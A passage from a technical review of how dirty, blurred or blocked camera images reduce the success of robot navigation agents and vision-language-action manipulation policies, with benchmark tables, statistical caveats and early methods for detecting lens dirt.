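Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the effect of poor stopping by ending each episode automatically as soon as the goal was in range. This raised ObjectNav success by 7.1 percentage points with clean images and by 13.9 points, from 4.6% to about 18.5%, under defocus combined with a steady sideways drift in the robot's movements. Automatic stopping thus reduced the gap between the two conditions from 26.5 points to 19.7, so poor stopping accounts for about a quarter of the original gap, and the rest comes from agents that never reached the object.

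Small errors in movement added little to the harm from bad images. Drift alone lowered PointNav success by 3 points, but with spatter it lowered success by only 0.7 points, from 33.6% to 32.9%. An agent that gets a new position reading at every step can correct a slight drift even when its camera is dirty, which may explain the small effect.

### Longer routes

The robot's success rate also fell more on longer routes. This table gives PointNav success rates with a colour camera by the length of the shortest path to the goal.

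| Corruption | Up to 2.28 m | 2.29 to 4.39 m | 4.40 to 9.61 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Low light | 99.4% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Cracked lens | 94.1% | 80.1% | 70.5% |
| Spatter | 74.9% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

Part of this is because a longer drive gives the robot more chances to fail. If spatter caused the same risk of failure on every metre, and the typical route was at the middle of its distance range, the 74.9% for short routes would imply about 43% for medium routes and 17% for long ones. The robot did much worse than that on medium routes, but success fell less steeply from medium to long ones.

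If errors compounded over the whole route, the decline would instead get steeper with distance. The layout of the apartments is a more likely explanation. A goal 1 metre away is often straight ahead, while one 3 metres away may be behind a wall, so the agent has to find a doorway. In low light, the loss does grow faster than the distance. Errors could be compounding there, or longer routes could pass through more places that are hard to see in the dark.

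PointNav agents that still reached the goal also took less direct routes. With clean images, the shortest path averaged 84% of the distance that successful agents drove. Under defocus, it averaged 71%. Motion blur reduced the success rate by only 3 points, but it lowered this average to 77%.

### Mixed results from augmentation and adaptation

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried two common remedies on the colour-only PointNav agent. One was data augmentation with random crops, shifts and colour changes during training. The other was self-supervised adaptation, in which the agent trains on an extra task in the corrupted apartments without rewards. In one version, the network predicts how far each image has been rotated, in multiples of 90 degrees. In the other, it predicts which movement the robot made between two frames. This training adjusts the image-processing layers, ideally in a way that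 also helps navigation.

| Method | Clean | Narrowed view | Defocus | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Augmentation | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |
| Rotation task in training only | 98.7% | 45.0% | 32.2% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
| Rotation task, with adaptation | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Movement task in training only | 98.5% | 45.7% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 20.4% |
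| Movement task, with adaptation | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |

Augmentation helped most with the narrowed view, where it did nearly as well as continued training with rewards. Random crops also remove the edges of an image, so this fits the finding by Mintun and colleagues that classifiers benefit from training images resembling the test corruption. But the same augmentation worsened results under spatter.

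Adaptation with the rotation task nearly doubled success under spatter, but it lowered success with a cracked lens by more than 20 points. Adaptation with the movement task made the agent perform worse even when the images were clean. Either kind of adaptation could therefore do more harm than good if the operator didn't know which fault the camera had.

Researchers still use these corruptions. *SpikingNav*, from August 2026, describes a network whose artificial neurons accumulate input and pass on a signal only when the total exceeds a threshold. On ObjectNav, the network raised average success under the seven corruptions from 8.5% to 13.7%. Success with clean images also rose, from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the share of clean success retained under corruption rose from 27% to 40%.

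A threshold of this kind can suppress brief disturbances, but a fixed smear affects every frame similarly, so its effects could accumulate until they exceed the threshold. The published average does not show how well the network would perform in that case.

### Agents that follow written directions

Many newer agents use transformers and much more pretraining, and often follow written directions instead of driving to coordinates. In *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN*, Kang, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) ran HAMT, a pretrained transformer agent, on Room-to-Room with five of the corruptions from the 2021 benchmark. They chose severity 3 because they considered stronger settings unrealistic.

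HAMT's success rate fell from 66.2% to 62.6% in low light, 59.1% under motion blur, 58.7% under spatter, 55.2% under defocus and 51.7% under speckle noise. Defocus did more harm than spatter, the reverse of the PointNav result. The order is almost the same as the 2021 classifier's at severity 5, with only spatter and motion blur swapped (ρ = 0.9), though five points would agree this closely by chance about once in 24 times. For the PointNav agent, the same five corruptions at severity 3 give a ρ of 0.2.

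HAMT's weaknesses probably come more from its task than from its encoder. Kang and colleagues attribute them to the encoder's training on ImageNet, but the PointNav agent's encoder was also trained on ImageNet. In this version of Room-to-Room, the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints, so it can't hit a table or miss a gap between two chairs. Its main difficulty is matching the view with a phrase such as "the bathroom on your left", which is much closer to classification.

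HAMT also wandered more. Its average path grew from 11.5 metres with clean images to 13.3 metres under spatter and 13.9 metres under defocus.

A faster variant, which skips many of the 36 views at each viewpoint to save computation, had particular trouble stopping. With clean images, it came within 3 metres of the goal in 72% of episodes and stopped there in 60%. Under spatter, it came that close in 67% but stopped there in only 49%. Kang and colleagues describe one agent that should have stopped at the top of a staircase but went on into the next room and kept turning until it ran out of steps.

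### Seven newer agents in a 2026 benchmark

Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of agents in their 2026 benchmark. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav follow written directions, while WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM look for a named object. Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success by only about 6 to 7% on average.

These losses look small next to those from 2021, but the tasks, corruption formulas and severity scales differ, so the gap does not show that pretraining has solved the problem. A fair comparison would test the old and new agents on the same corrupted episodes.

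The black disc that imitates a smudge in the centre of the lens did more harm. Performance fell by about 13% for NaVid and Uni-NaVid and about 28% for PSL, all of which use only a colour camera. When a robot's camera faces forward, the centre of the image often contains the path ahead and the far end of the corridor.

Agents with depth sensing generally lost less performance, both with the disc and when random frames went black. But the agents differ in much more than their sensors, so this is weaker evidence that depth helps than the matched pairs from 2021. Even when agents reached the goal with corrupted images, they usually took longer and less efficient paths.

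VLFM kept 94% of its success on average across the eight image corruptions, the best of the seven. It uses depth to map the rooms and a pretrained vision-language model to select the most promising unexplored area. Jiang and colleagues think separating these two tasks protects it, because even a fairly noisy image still gives a general impression of the room. NaVid, which predicts its movements from colour video, kept 62% on Room-Across-Room.

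### When the depth image is bad

Because of the same design, random noise in the depth readings cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0%. L3MVN's rate fell from 50% to 2%, while WMNav's fell only from 55% to 49% and ETPNav's from 56% to 53%.

How an agent combines colour and depth images therefore matters as much as having both. Averaged over four depth corruptions, ETPNav and WMNav each kept 87% of their success, but ETPNav kept 79% of its path-weighted score, compared with 86% for WMNav. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone. WMNav decides from colour images and uses depth only to place things in space.

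Missing depth readings probably resemble the effect of a dirty window more closely than random noise does. They lowered ETPNav's success rate from 56% to 37% and L3MVN's from 50% to 25%. Jiang and colleagues designed this corruption to imitate glass and reflective surfaces, but a patch of mud in front of a depth camera could also leave a hole in its image. If the mud also covered the colour camera, the robot would lose both views of that part of the room.

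Two of the agents also ran on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean images, ETPNav and Uni-NaVid each reached the goal in 25 steps. In low light with sensor noise, ETPNav took 50 steps and Uni-NaVid failed. When frames went black at random, ETPNav took 52 steps and Uni-NaVid failed. This agrees with the simulated results for agents with and without depth. However, the test included neither dirt nor blur, and a single step count for each condition doesn't show how much the results vary.

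### Blur, fog and loss of contrast

*FlowDec* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied NaVid more closely before testing its own method for restoring images. It used continuous versions of Room-to-Room and Room-Across-Room, in which the agent moves in small steps instead of jumping between viewpoints. The table shows success rates for six of the paper's twelve corruptions.

| Corruption | Room-to-Room | Room-Across-Room |
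|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 45.7% |
| Defocus | 33.1% | 40.6% |
| Motion blur | 26.6% | 42.3% |
| Brightness change | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Snow | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| Low contrast | 20.6% | 29.3% |
| Fog | 17.3% | 29.2% |

Zhang and Chen describe the effect of blur as minimal and that of fog and snow as severe. This is fair for Room-Across-Room, where motion blur reduced the success rate by 7% relative to clean images and fog reduced it by 36%. On Room-to-Room, the reductions were 36% for motion blur and 20% for defocus, which are not minimal, although fog was still much worse at 58%.

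The paper attributes the difference to NaVid's training data, which included motion blur and varied lighting but little bad weather. NaVid may also have trouble when all differences in brightness become small, since low contrast, which is not a kind of weather, did almost as much harm as fog on Room-to-Room and the same on Room-Across-Room.

Simulated fog resembles a film of grease, so a greasy lens could be a bigger problem for NaVid than a slightly unfocused one. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, ResNet-50 made more errors under defocus than under fog. Either ranking could reverse if the corruptions were simulated at different strengths.

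Blur also harms other recent agents. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that motion blur reduced StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3% and JanusVLN's path-weighted score from 56.8% to 4.2%.

Wang and colleagues' own agent, StereoNav, lost only 8.2% of its performance under the strongest motion blur. They credit its two side-by-side cameras and its training to estimate depth from them. But StereoNav also receives the approximate location of its target, which software draws into every image as a marker. As with the coordinates in PointNav, the agent can use the marker to work out where to go even if it can't recognise anything in the room. The comparison uses the complete agent, so it does not show how much of the robustness comes from the marker.

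### A changed action and a failed episode

A robot may still reach its goal even if a corrupted image changes its next action. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on both the next action and reaching the goal in four agents that follow written directions. These agents keep a selection of earlier images as a visual memory. The researchers blurred part of this memory, starting with the oldest images, and left the current image clear.

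To measure the change in actions, Makowski and colleagues moved each agent along the correct route, whatever it predicted, and compared its planned movements with and without the blur. For h planned actions, the score is

δ = (1/h) · Σ [MSE(a, ã) + λ · ∠(φ, φ̃)].

Here a and φ are the position and heading the robot would have after each action, and ã and φ̃ are the same quantities with the blurred memory. MSE is the mean squared difference between the positions, ∠ is the angle between the headings, and λ sets how much turning counts relative to moving. A large δ means the blur changed the plan, but the new plan may be just as good. For example, the robot might pass a table on the left instead of the right.

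They then let the agents act on their own predictions and measured success in a closed loop.

| Agent | No blur | 50% of memory blurred | 70% | 90% | Share of success kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 35.8% | 64% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 30.6% | 21.6% | 45% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 32.8% | 14.2% | 28% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 32.8% | 15.7% | 27% |

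CorrectNav's planned actions changed substantially when its memory was blurry, yet its success rate fell by the smallest proportion. AwareVLN's actions changed less, but its success rate fell by almost three-quarters. Makowski and colleagues found no apparent correlation between how much an agent's actions changed and how much its success rate fell. They conclude that robustness depends mainly on whether an agent can use its other inputs, such as the current image and the instructions, to recover.

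With four agents, a correlation would be hard to detect in any case. The sensitivity scores are also relative to each agent's own range, because the agents plan different numbers of steps ahead. The success rates are consistent with about 134 episodes per condition, which gives a standard error of around 4 percentage points. The small losses at 50% blur may therefore be partly noise, but the losses at 90% are much too large to be explained that way.

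Sensitivity has another weakness as a guide to which smears are dangerous. Makowski and colleagues marked the image areas they considered important for the next movement at 200 decision points. Between 48% and 66% of the pixels with the most influence on the agents' actions lay in these areas. A smear over a seemingly irrelevant stretch of wall could therefore change an action, but the closed-loop results suggest that the agent may recover.

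A dirty lens would make recovery harder than in this experiment because it would degrade the current image as well as those in memory. The agent would then have only its instructions and any other sensors to correct a wrong turn.

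## Manipulation: what robot arms lose when the camera is impaired

The navigation robots succeeded if they stopped within a set distance of the goal, which ranged from 20 centimetres to 3 metres depending on the task. A gripper reaching for a cup may have only a centimetre to spare. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much error an arm tolerates by adding noise to the actions of π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum value cut its success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. A smear causes a steadier error than random noise, but these figures suggest that even a small shift in the actions can spoil a grasp.

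The results below are for policies without added protection against bad images, even where a paper's main purpose was to test a remedy.

### Oil, plastic and mesh on real lenses

Tests that put something on the lens deserve the most weight, because they don't depend on a programmer's idea of what dirt looks like. Fu and colleagues ran such tests, using oil and a plastic cover, on a two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist.

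They ran two unprotected policies on it. π0.5, a 3-billion-parameter successor to π0, had learned from a large mix of robot and web data before training on the test tasks. VLA-Adapter has 0.5 billion parameters, and its only robot data were the demonstrations for these tasks. The table shows successes in 10 trials.

| Task | π0.5, clean | π0.5, oil | π0.5, plastic | VLA-Adapter, clean | VLA-Adapter, oil | VLA-Adapter, plastic |
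|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Throw a basketball | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Pour water | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pack a doll in a box | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 40 | 33 | 25 | 21 | 23 | 14 | 8 |

Oil lowered π0.5's score by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task, and the plastic cover lowered it by 20 to 40. The cover did at least as much harm as the oil in every row. Fu and colleagues do not say in their text which of the three cameras they treated, so the robot may still have had a clear view from the other two.

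Lee and colleagues do specify which cameras were impaired. They ran SmolVLA on a single arm with one overhead camera and one wrist camera. In some trials, an operator placed a mesh in front of the overhead lens about 30% of the way through. In others, software added strong blur or fog to both cameras' images from the same point. The table shows successes in 20 trials.

| Task | Clean | Mesh, overhead camera | Simulated blur, both cameras | Simulated fog, both cameras |
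|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two toy cats in two cups | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Stack blocks and fill a cup | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering one camera reduced total successes from 30 to 6 out of 60, although the wrist camera remained clear. The arm often completed part of a task. Its average progress, with partial credit for each sub-goal, was 0.51 out of 1 across the mesh trials and another set in which the operator switched off the lights. The arm may have earned some of that credit before the disruption.

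Performance fell most on the two-cats task. A wrist camera shows what is under the gripper, so the policy may have needed the overhead view to find the second cat on the far side of the table. The light blocked by the mesh probably mattered less than the loss of contrast. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on the same type of arm and found that the recorded images were barely darker when the room light fell to about one eleventh. A camera that compensates for a dark room can also compensate for light blocked by the mesh, but it can't restore lost contrast at the edges of an object such as a cup.

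### How much ten trials can show

With so few trials, chance alone can produce large differences. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. With oil on the lens, π0.5 packed the doll 5 times out of 10. The formula then gives (0.692 ± 0.365)/1.384, or 24% to 76%. Its 8 clean successes are compatible with anything from 49% to 94%, so the two intervals overlap widely. Even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

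Tested individually, only one of the 16 drops in the first table is statistically significant at the 5% level. That drop is VLA-Adapter's fall from 8 successes to 2 in pick and place behind the plastic cover. But all 16 results are worse than their clean counterparts, which would rarely happen by chance.

Pooling the four tasks gives a better estimate. Oil reduced π0.5's success by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 38, and the plastic cover reduced it by 30 points, with an interval of 9 to 47. The mesh reduced SmolVLA's success by 40 points, with an interval of 24 to 53. It is therefore fairly certain that the two covers reduced success, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. For oil, the data barely rule out the possibility that it had no effect on π0.5.

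These intervals assume that trials are independent. But if someone nudges a camera or places the objects slightly differently, all ten trials in a block may go badly. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* therefore repeats one 10-trial block on the same day to measure how much a block's results vary when nothing has changed.

### Simulated water drops and a black square

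Simulators allow many more trials, but the faults are less realistic. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO-10 and SmolVLA on both LIBERO-10 and Meta-World, using the semi-transparent drops and central black square described earlier.

| Corruption | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 43% | 58% |
| Water drops | 68% | 11% | 40% |
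| Central black square | 65% | 16% | 33% |
| Sensor noise | 87% | 13% | 27.6% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 1% | 20% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 0% | 20.6% |

The fall from 90% to 2% highlighted in the abstract came from the denser black lines. These imitate a fault in the video signal, such as electromagnetic interference, and cut through every object in the picture. Dirt usually leaves larger areas intact. Under the two corruptions that resemble something on the lens, π0.5 kept about three-quarters of its success rate with clean images.

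With water drops in the camera image, SmolVLA kept only about a quarter of its success rate on LIBERO-10 but more than two-thirds on Meta-World. The same procedure generated the water drops for both benchmarks, so the policy alone does not determine the loss. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and image sizes, and SmolVLA was trained separately for each.

The paper does not report the number of episodes. The LIBERO-10 results are all whole percentages, which would be consistent with 100 episodes per condition. In that case, the 68% for water drops would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and π0.5's results for the drops, the square and the sparser lines would be too close to rank.

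### Mud, fog and blur on LIBERO

Fu and colleagues ran a much larger set of simulations, with up to 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 3 to 5. Besides π0.5 and VLA-Adapter, they tested OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions in chunks. Each cell in the table gives success at severity 3, then at severity 5.

| Tasks and corruption | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter |
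|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, clean | 80.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| Spatial, defocus | 0 / 0 | 85.6 / 46.8 | 43.2 / 6.8 | 77.8 / 6.6 |
| Spatial, glass blur | 0 / 0 | 84.4 / 42.6 | 59.8 / 9.0 | 72.6 / 8.0 |
| Spatial, fog | 74.6 / 38.0 | 90.4 / 73.0 | 96.8 / 81.0 | 98.6 / 93.6 |
| Spatial, spatter | 65.4 / 3.8 | 93.2 / 84.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 98.4 / 88.0 |
| Spatial, average of 19 | 40.9 / 14.7 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 88.3 / 62.4 | 93.7 / 58.5 |
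| Long, clean | 55.5% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 94.4% |
| Long, defocus | 0 / 0 | 57.8 / 11.0 | 10.6 / 0 | 19.6 / 0 |
| Long, fog | 51.0 / 20.2 | 81.6 / 37.8 | 87.6 / 50.2 | 52.4 / 12.6 |
| Long, spatter | 36.0 / 2.2 | 88.6 / 71.8 | 94.0 / 90.0 | 82.4 / 36.2 |
| Long, average of 18 | 20.5 / 7.0 | 77.6 / 40.3 | 76.1 / 47.7 | 63.5 / 26.2 |

At severity 5, π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO-Spatial falls from 98.4% to 62.4%. That average combines near-perfect results under spatter with near-total failure under defocus. Whether the policy is suitable therefore depends on which impairment the user expects, such as mud on the lens or a jammed focus mechanism.

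The defocus results apply only to serious faults, since even severity 3 is far blurrier than the close-up view in the earlier wrist-camera example. OpenVLA failed completely at severity 3. On CALVIN, VLA-Adapter completed an average of 4.14 instructions in a row with clean images, 0.41 with severity-3 defocus and none at severity 5.

The spatter results probably understate the effect of real contamination. Simulated mud lowered π0.5's score by about 2 points on both groups of tasks, while real oil and plastic lowered it by 20 and 30 points on the physical robot. The simulated mud may also have changed position from one image to the next, while a plastic cover stays in place.

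The same corruption can affect tasks very differently. Under severity-5 fog, VLA-Adapter had a success rate of 93.6% on LIBERO-Spatial but 0.2% on LIBERO-Object, where the robot has to pick out the right object. π0.5 still reached 97.2% on LIBERO-Object under the same fog. The most harmful corruption also varies by policy. In Lee and colleagues' simulations on LIBERO-10, glass blur cut the success rate of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, from 81.5% to 40.0%, while fog cut it only to 78.0%. Fog harmed SmolVLA more than glass blur did.

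### The same blur on a real robot

Fu and colleagues also added two of the software corruptions, defocus and sensor noise, to images from their physical robot. Averaged over the four tasks, π0.5's performance fell by 26 percentage points with defocus at severities 3 to 5 and by 62 with sensor noise at severities 2 to 4. In simulation, defocus was more harmful than noise. Performance over the four LIBERO groups fell by about 70 points with defocus at the same severities, but by only about 6 with noise at severities 3 and 4.

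Blur may have been milder on the robot because software shrank the camera images after adding it. However, shrinking an image also averages out noise, so this can't explain why noise did so much more damage on the robot. It may matter more that the two versions of π0.5 had learned different tasks from different demonstrations. Whatever the cause, a simulator's ranking of faults may not hold for a real arm, even when the same software produces the faults.

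### Blocked regions

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, from misleading instructions to delayed commands. Blocking part of the image was the most harmful. The policies kept an average of 32.7% of their undisturbed success rate, with individual policies ranging from 23% to 44%. These averages cover three severities, with 200 episodes at each, so chance can't explain much of the loss.

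The policies differed more under blur. With defocus, they kept between 23% and 68% of their clean success. π0.5 kept 34%, close to the 28% implied by Fu and colleagues' results for severities 3 to 5. With motion blur, TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its clean success at every severity, while π0.5 fell from 67% at the mildest to 0.5% at the strongest.

Blocking part of the image is not always this harmful. In *PolicyTrim* (2026), an unmodified baseline still succeeded in 83.2% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes with "50% random occlusion". Many small patches can leave an object's outline recognisable, while one large patch can hide the object completely. The percentage of the image covered is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size and position of the patches and whether they move between frames.

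### When the wrist camera stays clean

A second camera helps most if it stays clean. Lee and colleagues tested this with SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, starting the corruption mid-episode. Average success fell from 71.5% to 43.9% when they corrupted both cameras, but only to 54.0% when they corrupted just the scene camera, so a clean wrist view prevented a little over a third of the loss. The clean view helped most under Gaussian blur, where it raised success from 25.0% to 43.0%, and least under fog, where it raised success from 46.0% to 52.5%.

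Fei and colleagues compared ten policies under the blur and fog of LIBERO-Plus's "sensor noise" category, which affects only the scene camera.

| Policy | Clean | Sensor noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% | 89% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 84% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups together | 97.6% | 76.3% | 78% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 73.8% | 76% |
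| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 54% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 27% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 25% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 17.6% | 20% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 12.2% | 15% |

Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT hardly changed its success rate without corruption but lowered its success rate under corruption by 25 points. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which Fei and colleagues identify as the three policies that rely only on the scene camera, are at the bottom of the table. When the researchers replaced the scene image with a black frame, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both images black, success was close to zero.

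The test favours policies with a wrist camera because it never impairs that camera. Steam from a sink could fog both lenses, and a wrist camera is closer to the splashes. In the mesh test, SmolVLA lost four-fifths of its successes on a real arm with a clean wrist camera, which is another reason not to rely on these percentages. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes a broader set of tests that remove either camera's view, or replace it with a constant image or a copy of the other camera's view.

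### Pretraining and the visual encoder

Large-scale pretraining seems to help, though not reliably. On LIBERO-Long at severity 5, π0.5 averaged 47.7%, compared with 26.2% for VLA-Adapter, which had no robot pretraining. On LIBERO-Spatial at severity 3, however, VLA-Adapter scored higher, with 93.7% against 88.3% for π0.5. OpenVLA did far worse than either, despite pretraining on more than 970,000 robot trajectories.

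*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh et al., 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, an imitation-learning model without VLA pretraining. π0.5 coped better with visual changes such as different colours, lighting and camera positions. However, none of the benchmark's 19 disturbances is a lens fault, so the result is only indirect evidence that π0.5 would cope better with an impaired camera.

How a policy generates its actions may also matter. Guo and colleagues found that π0 outperformed π0-FAST by 5.1 points across 17 disturbances. Both use the same vision-language model, so the researchers credit π0's way of generating actions. It gradually refines random noise into continuous actions, while π0-FAST outputs compressed action tokens. In the LIBERO-Plus table, π0 again has the higher success rate under corruption, but π0-FAST loses less relative to its clean result, so which is more robust depends on the measure.

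OpenVLA, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT all combine SigLIP and DINOv2, yet they kept 25%, 27% and 79% of their success on LIBERO-Plus, so the encoder's design does not determine how much success a model keeps. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera uses the same view as OpenVLA but kept 54%, compared with OpenVLA's 25%. The change in training and action output may account for that gain, and the wrist camera for most of the further rise to 79%. RIPT-VLA, which adds a stage of reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, lost slightly more than the original.

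Robustness varies with the kind of encoder. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) compares 15 pretrained vision models under changes in lighting, texture and surrounding objects. Models designed for manipulation were not consistently more robust than general ones. Among transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well the model's attention separated objects from their background. ImageNet accuracy was a weaker predictor.

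That result may not carry over to lens faults. A new tablecloth leaves the outline of a cup sharp, so an encoder that separates objects well can still use it, but grease on the lens weakens the outline. One could test this by training the same policy on top of different encoders, then running each with the same fixed smear on the lens.

### Long tasks and precise tasks

Success generally falls more on long tasks. Most tasks in LIBERO-Long have two steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. If the steps are independent, a policy that keeps a share r of its success on one-step tasks should keep about r² on two-step tasks. The table applies this rule to Fu and colleagues' results at severity 5 and Lee and colleagues' results for SmolVLA, taking r from the average of the three groups of shorter tasks.

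| Policy | Share kept on short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69% | 47% | 52% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| VLA-Adapter | 47% | 22% | 28% |
| SmolVLA | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| OpenVLA | 15% | 2% | 13% |

The extra step accounts for most of the additional loss in the first three policies. OpenVLA did better than predicted because it kept most of its success under a few corruptions and none under many others, and squaring the average of such uneven results makes the prediction too low. SmolVLA did worse than predicted, so something other than the number of steps must contribute to its losses on long tasks.

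The evidence that precise tasks suffer more is fairly weak. Fu and colleagues used pouring water to test precision on a physical robot. Plastic reduced π0.5's successes from 7 to 5 in that task and from 10 to 7 in pick and place, but 10 trials are too few to tell these losses apart. Block stacking, probably the most delicate of Lee and colleagues' tasks, had so few successes with clean images that the result could hardly get worse.

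A better test would vary only the required precision, for instance with cups of different widths. LIBERO-VPro instead varies which part of the image is hidden, separately covering the gripper, the point where the gripper meets the object, and the place where the object should go. This could show whether a small smear matters mainly when it covers a point of contact.

### Why the same policy gets different scores

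Published scores for the same policy can differ widely between papers, even without corruption. SmolVLA's clean success rate on LIBERO-10 is 43% in the paper by Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues and 71.5% in the one by Lee and colleagues. UniVLA's success rate on clean LIBERO tasks is 95.2% in the paper by Fei and colleagues and 79.0% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Both models need training on LIBERO, and a name such as "SmolVLA" can refer to several sets of trained weights.

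Test settings also affect the results. Chen and colleagues end every episode after 220 steps and have all seven policies execute 10 actions at a time. The shared settings make the comparison uniform but may suit some policies better than others. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of clean episodes, so 220 steps were normally enough for it, but a policy that needs several attempts to grasp a cup because the image is blurred may run out of time and fail.

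Corruptions with similar names can be quite different. On the same ten long tasks, water drops cut π0.5's success rate by 22 points in the test by Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues, while watery spatter at severity 3 did not reduce it in the test by Fu and colleagues. This may be largely because the drops blur the scene behind them, while the spatter only adds colour to it, and π0.5 is very sensitive to blur. The two papers' results are close when their settings nearly match. π0.5 succeeded 87% of the time under sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 in one paper, and 88.4% of the time under severity-3 noise, with a standard deviation of 0.18, in the other.

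The choice of episodes can also shift a score. Fei and colleagues first tested policies on a large set of generated tasks, then removed the tasks that all or most of the policies had solved. This lowered OpenVLA's score under sensor noise from 19.3% to 15.2%. They also sorted the remaining tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four policies solved each one. Level 5 tasks are those that none of the four solved, and this scale is separate from the blur function's settings, which also include a level 5.

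Some differences may be errors. In Fu and colleagues' detailed results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, the success rate with brightened images is 8.2% at severity 3, but 97.2% at severity 4 and 97.0% at severity 5. The 8.2% is almost certainly a misprint for 98.2%. Correcting it would raise the published severity-3 average from 87.2% to 92.2%.

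## Detecting a dirty lens and restoring the image

Software placed between the camera and the policy can look for dirt and raise an alarm, or it can try to repair the image.

### A region that stays still

Dirt on a lens keeps its place in the image while the scene moves behind it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, used this to find dirt on cameras mounted on vehicles. Their program accumulates the differences between frames, which in the simplest form means calculating

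D = |I₂ − I₁| + |I₃ − I₂| + … + |Iₙ − Iₙ₋₁|

for each pixel, where Iₙ is its brightness in frame n. A low total marks a region that has stayed the same during the drive. Part of the car's own bodywork would also have a low total, so the program then checks for blurred edges. Dirt is much too close to the lens to be in focus.

Gu and colleagues' equation for a dirty lens shows which kinds of dirt this method can find. If the total light stays constant, dirt multiplies the change in a pixel by a, the fraction of light that gets through. A pixel behind thick mud (a = 0) never changes. A pixel behind a thin film of grease with a = 0.8 keeps 80% of its change, so it is hard to distinguish from a clean view of a fairly plain wall.

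The method fails for the camera beside a robot arm's table. The camera, table, wall and cup all stay still, so nearly the whole image has a low total even when the lens is clean. Only the arm moves, so software could use the joint readings to calculate which pixels the arm should cross, then check that those pixels change. But it couldn't check the parts of the table that the arm hasn't reached yet.

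A wrist camera moves, but the gripper's fingers stay in the same place in its image and may also be blurred. Engineers can exclude that area from the check, but they will then miss any dirt there.

### Lost sharpness

Another sign of dirt is a local loss of sharpness, which software can measure as the average difference between neighbouring pixels in a small area. This works on a single image, so the camera doesn't have to move. But a bare tabletop also gives a low value because it has few sharp details, so a low value alone is weak evidence of dirt.

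A dirty lens is easier to detect on a stationary camera, because software can compare the current image with one recorded just after someone cleaned the lens. If the edge of a shelf has lost half its contrast and the lighting is the same, dirt, fog or poor focus is a likely cause. A moving robot has no such reference image, and its motion also blurs the picture.

### Networks that label soiling

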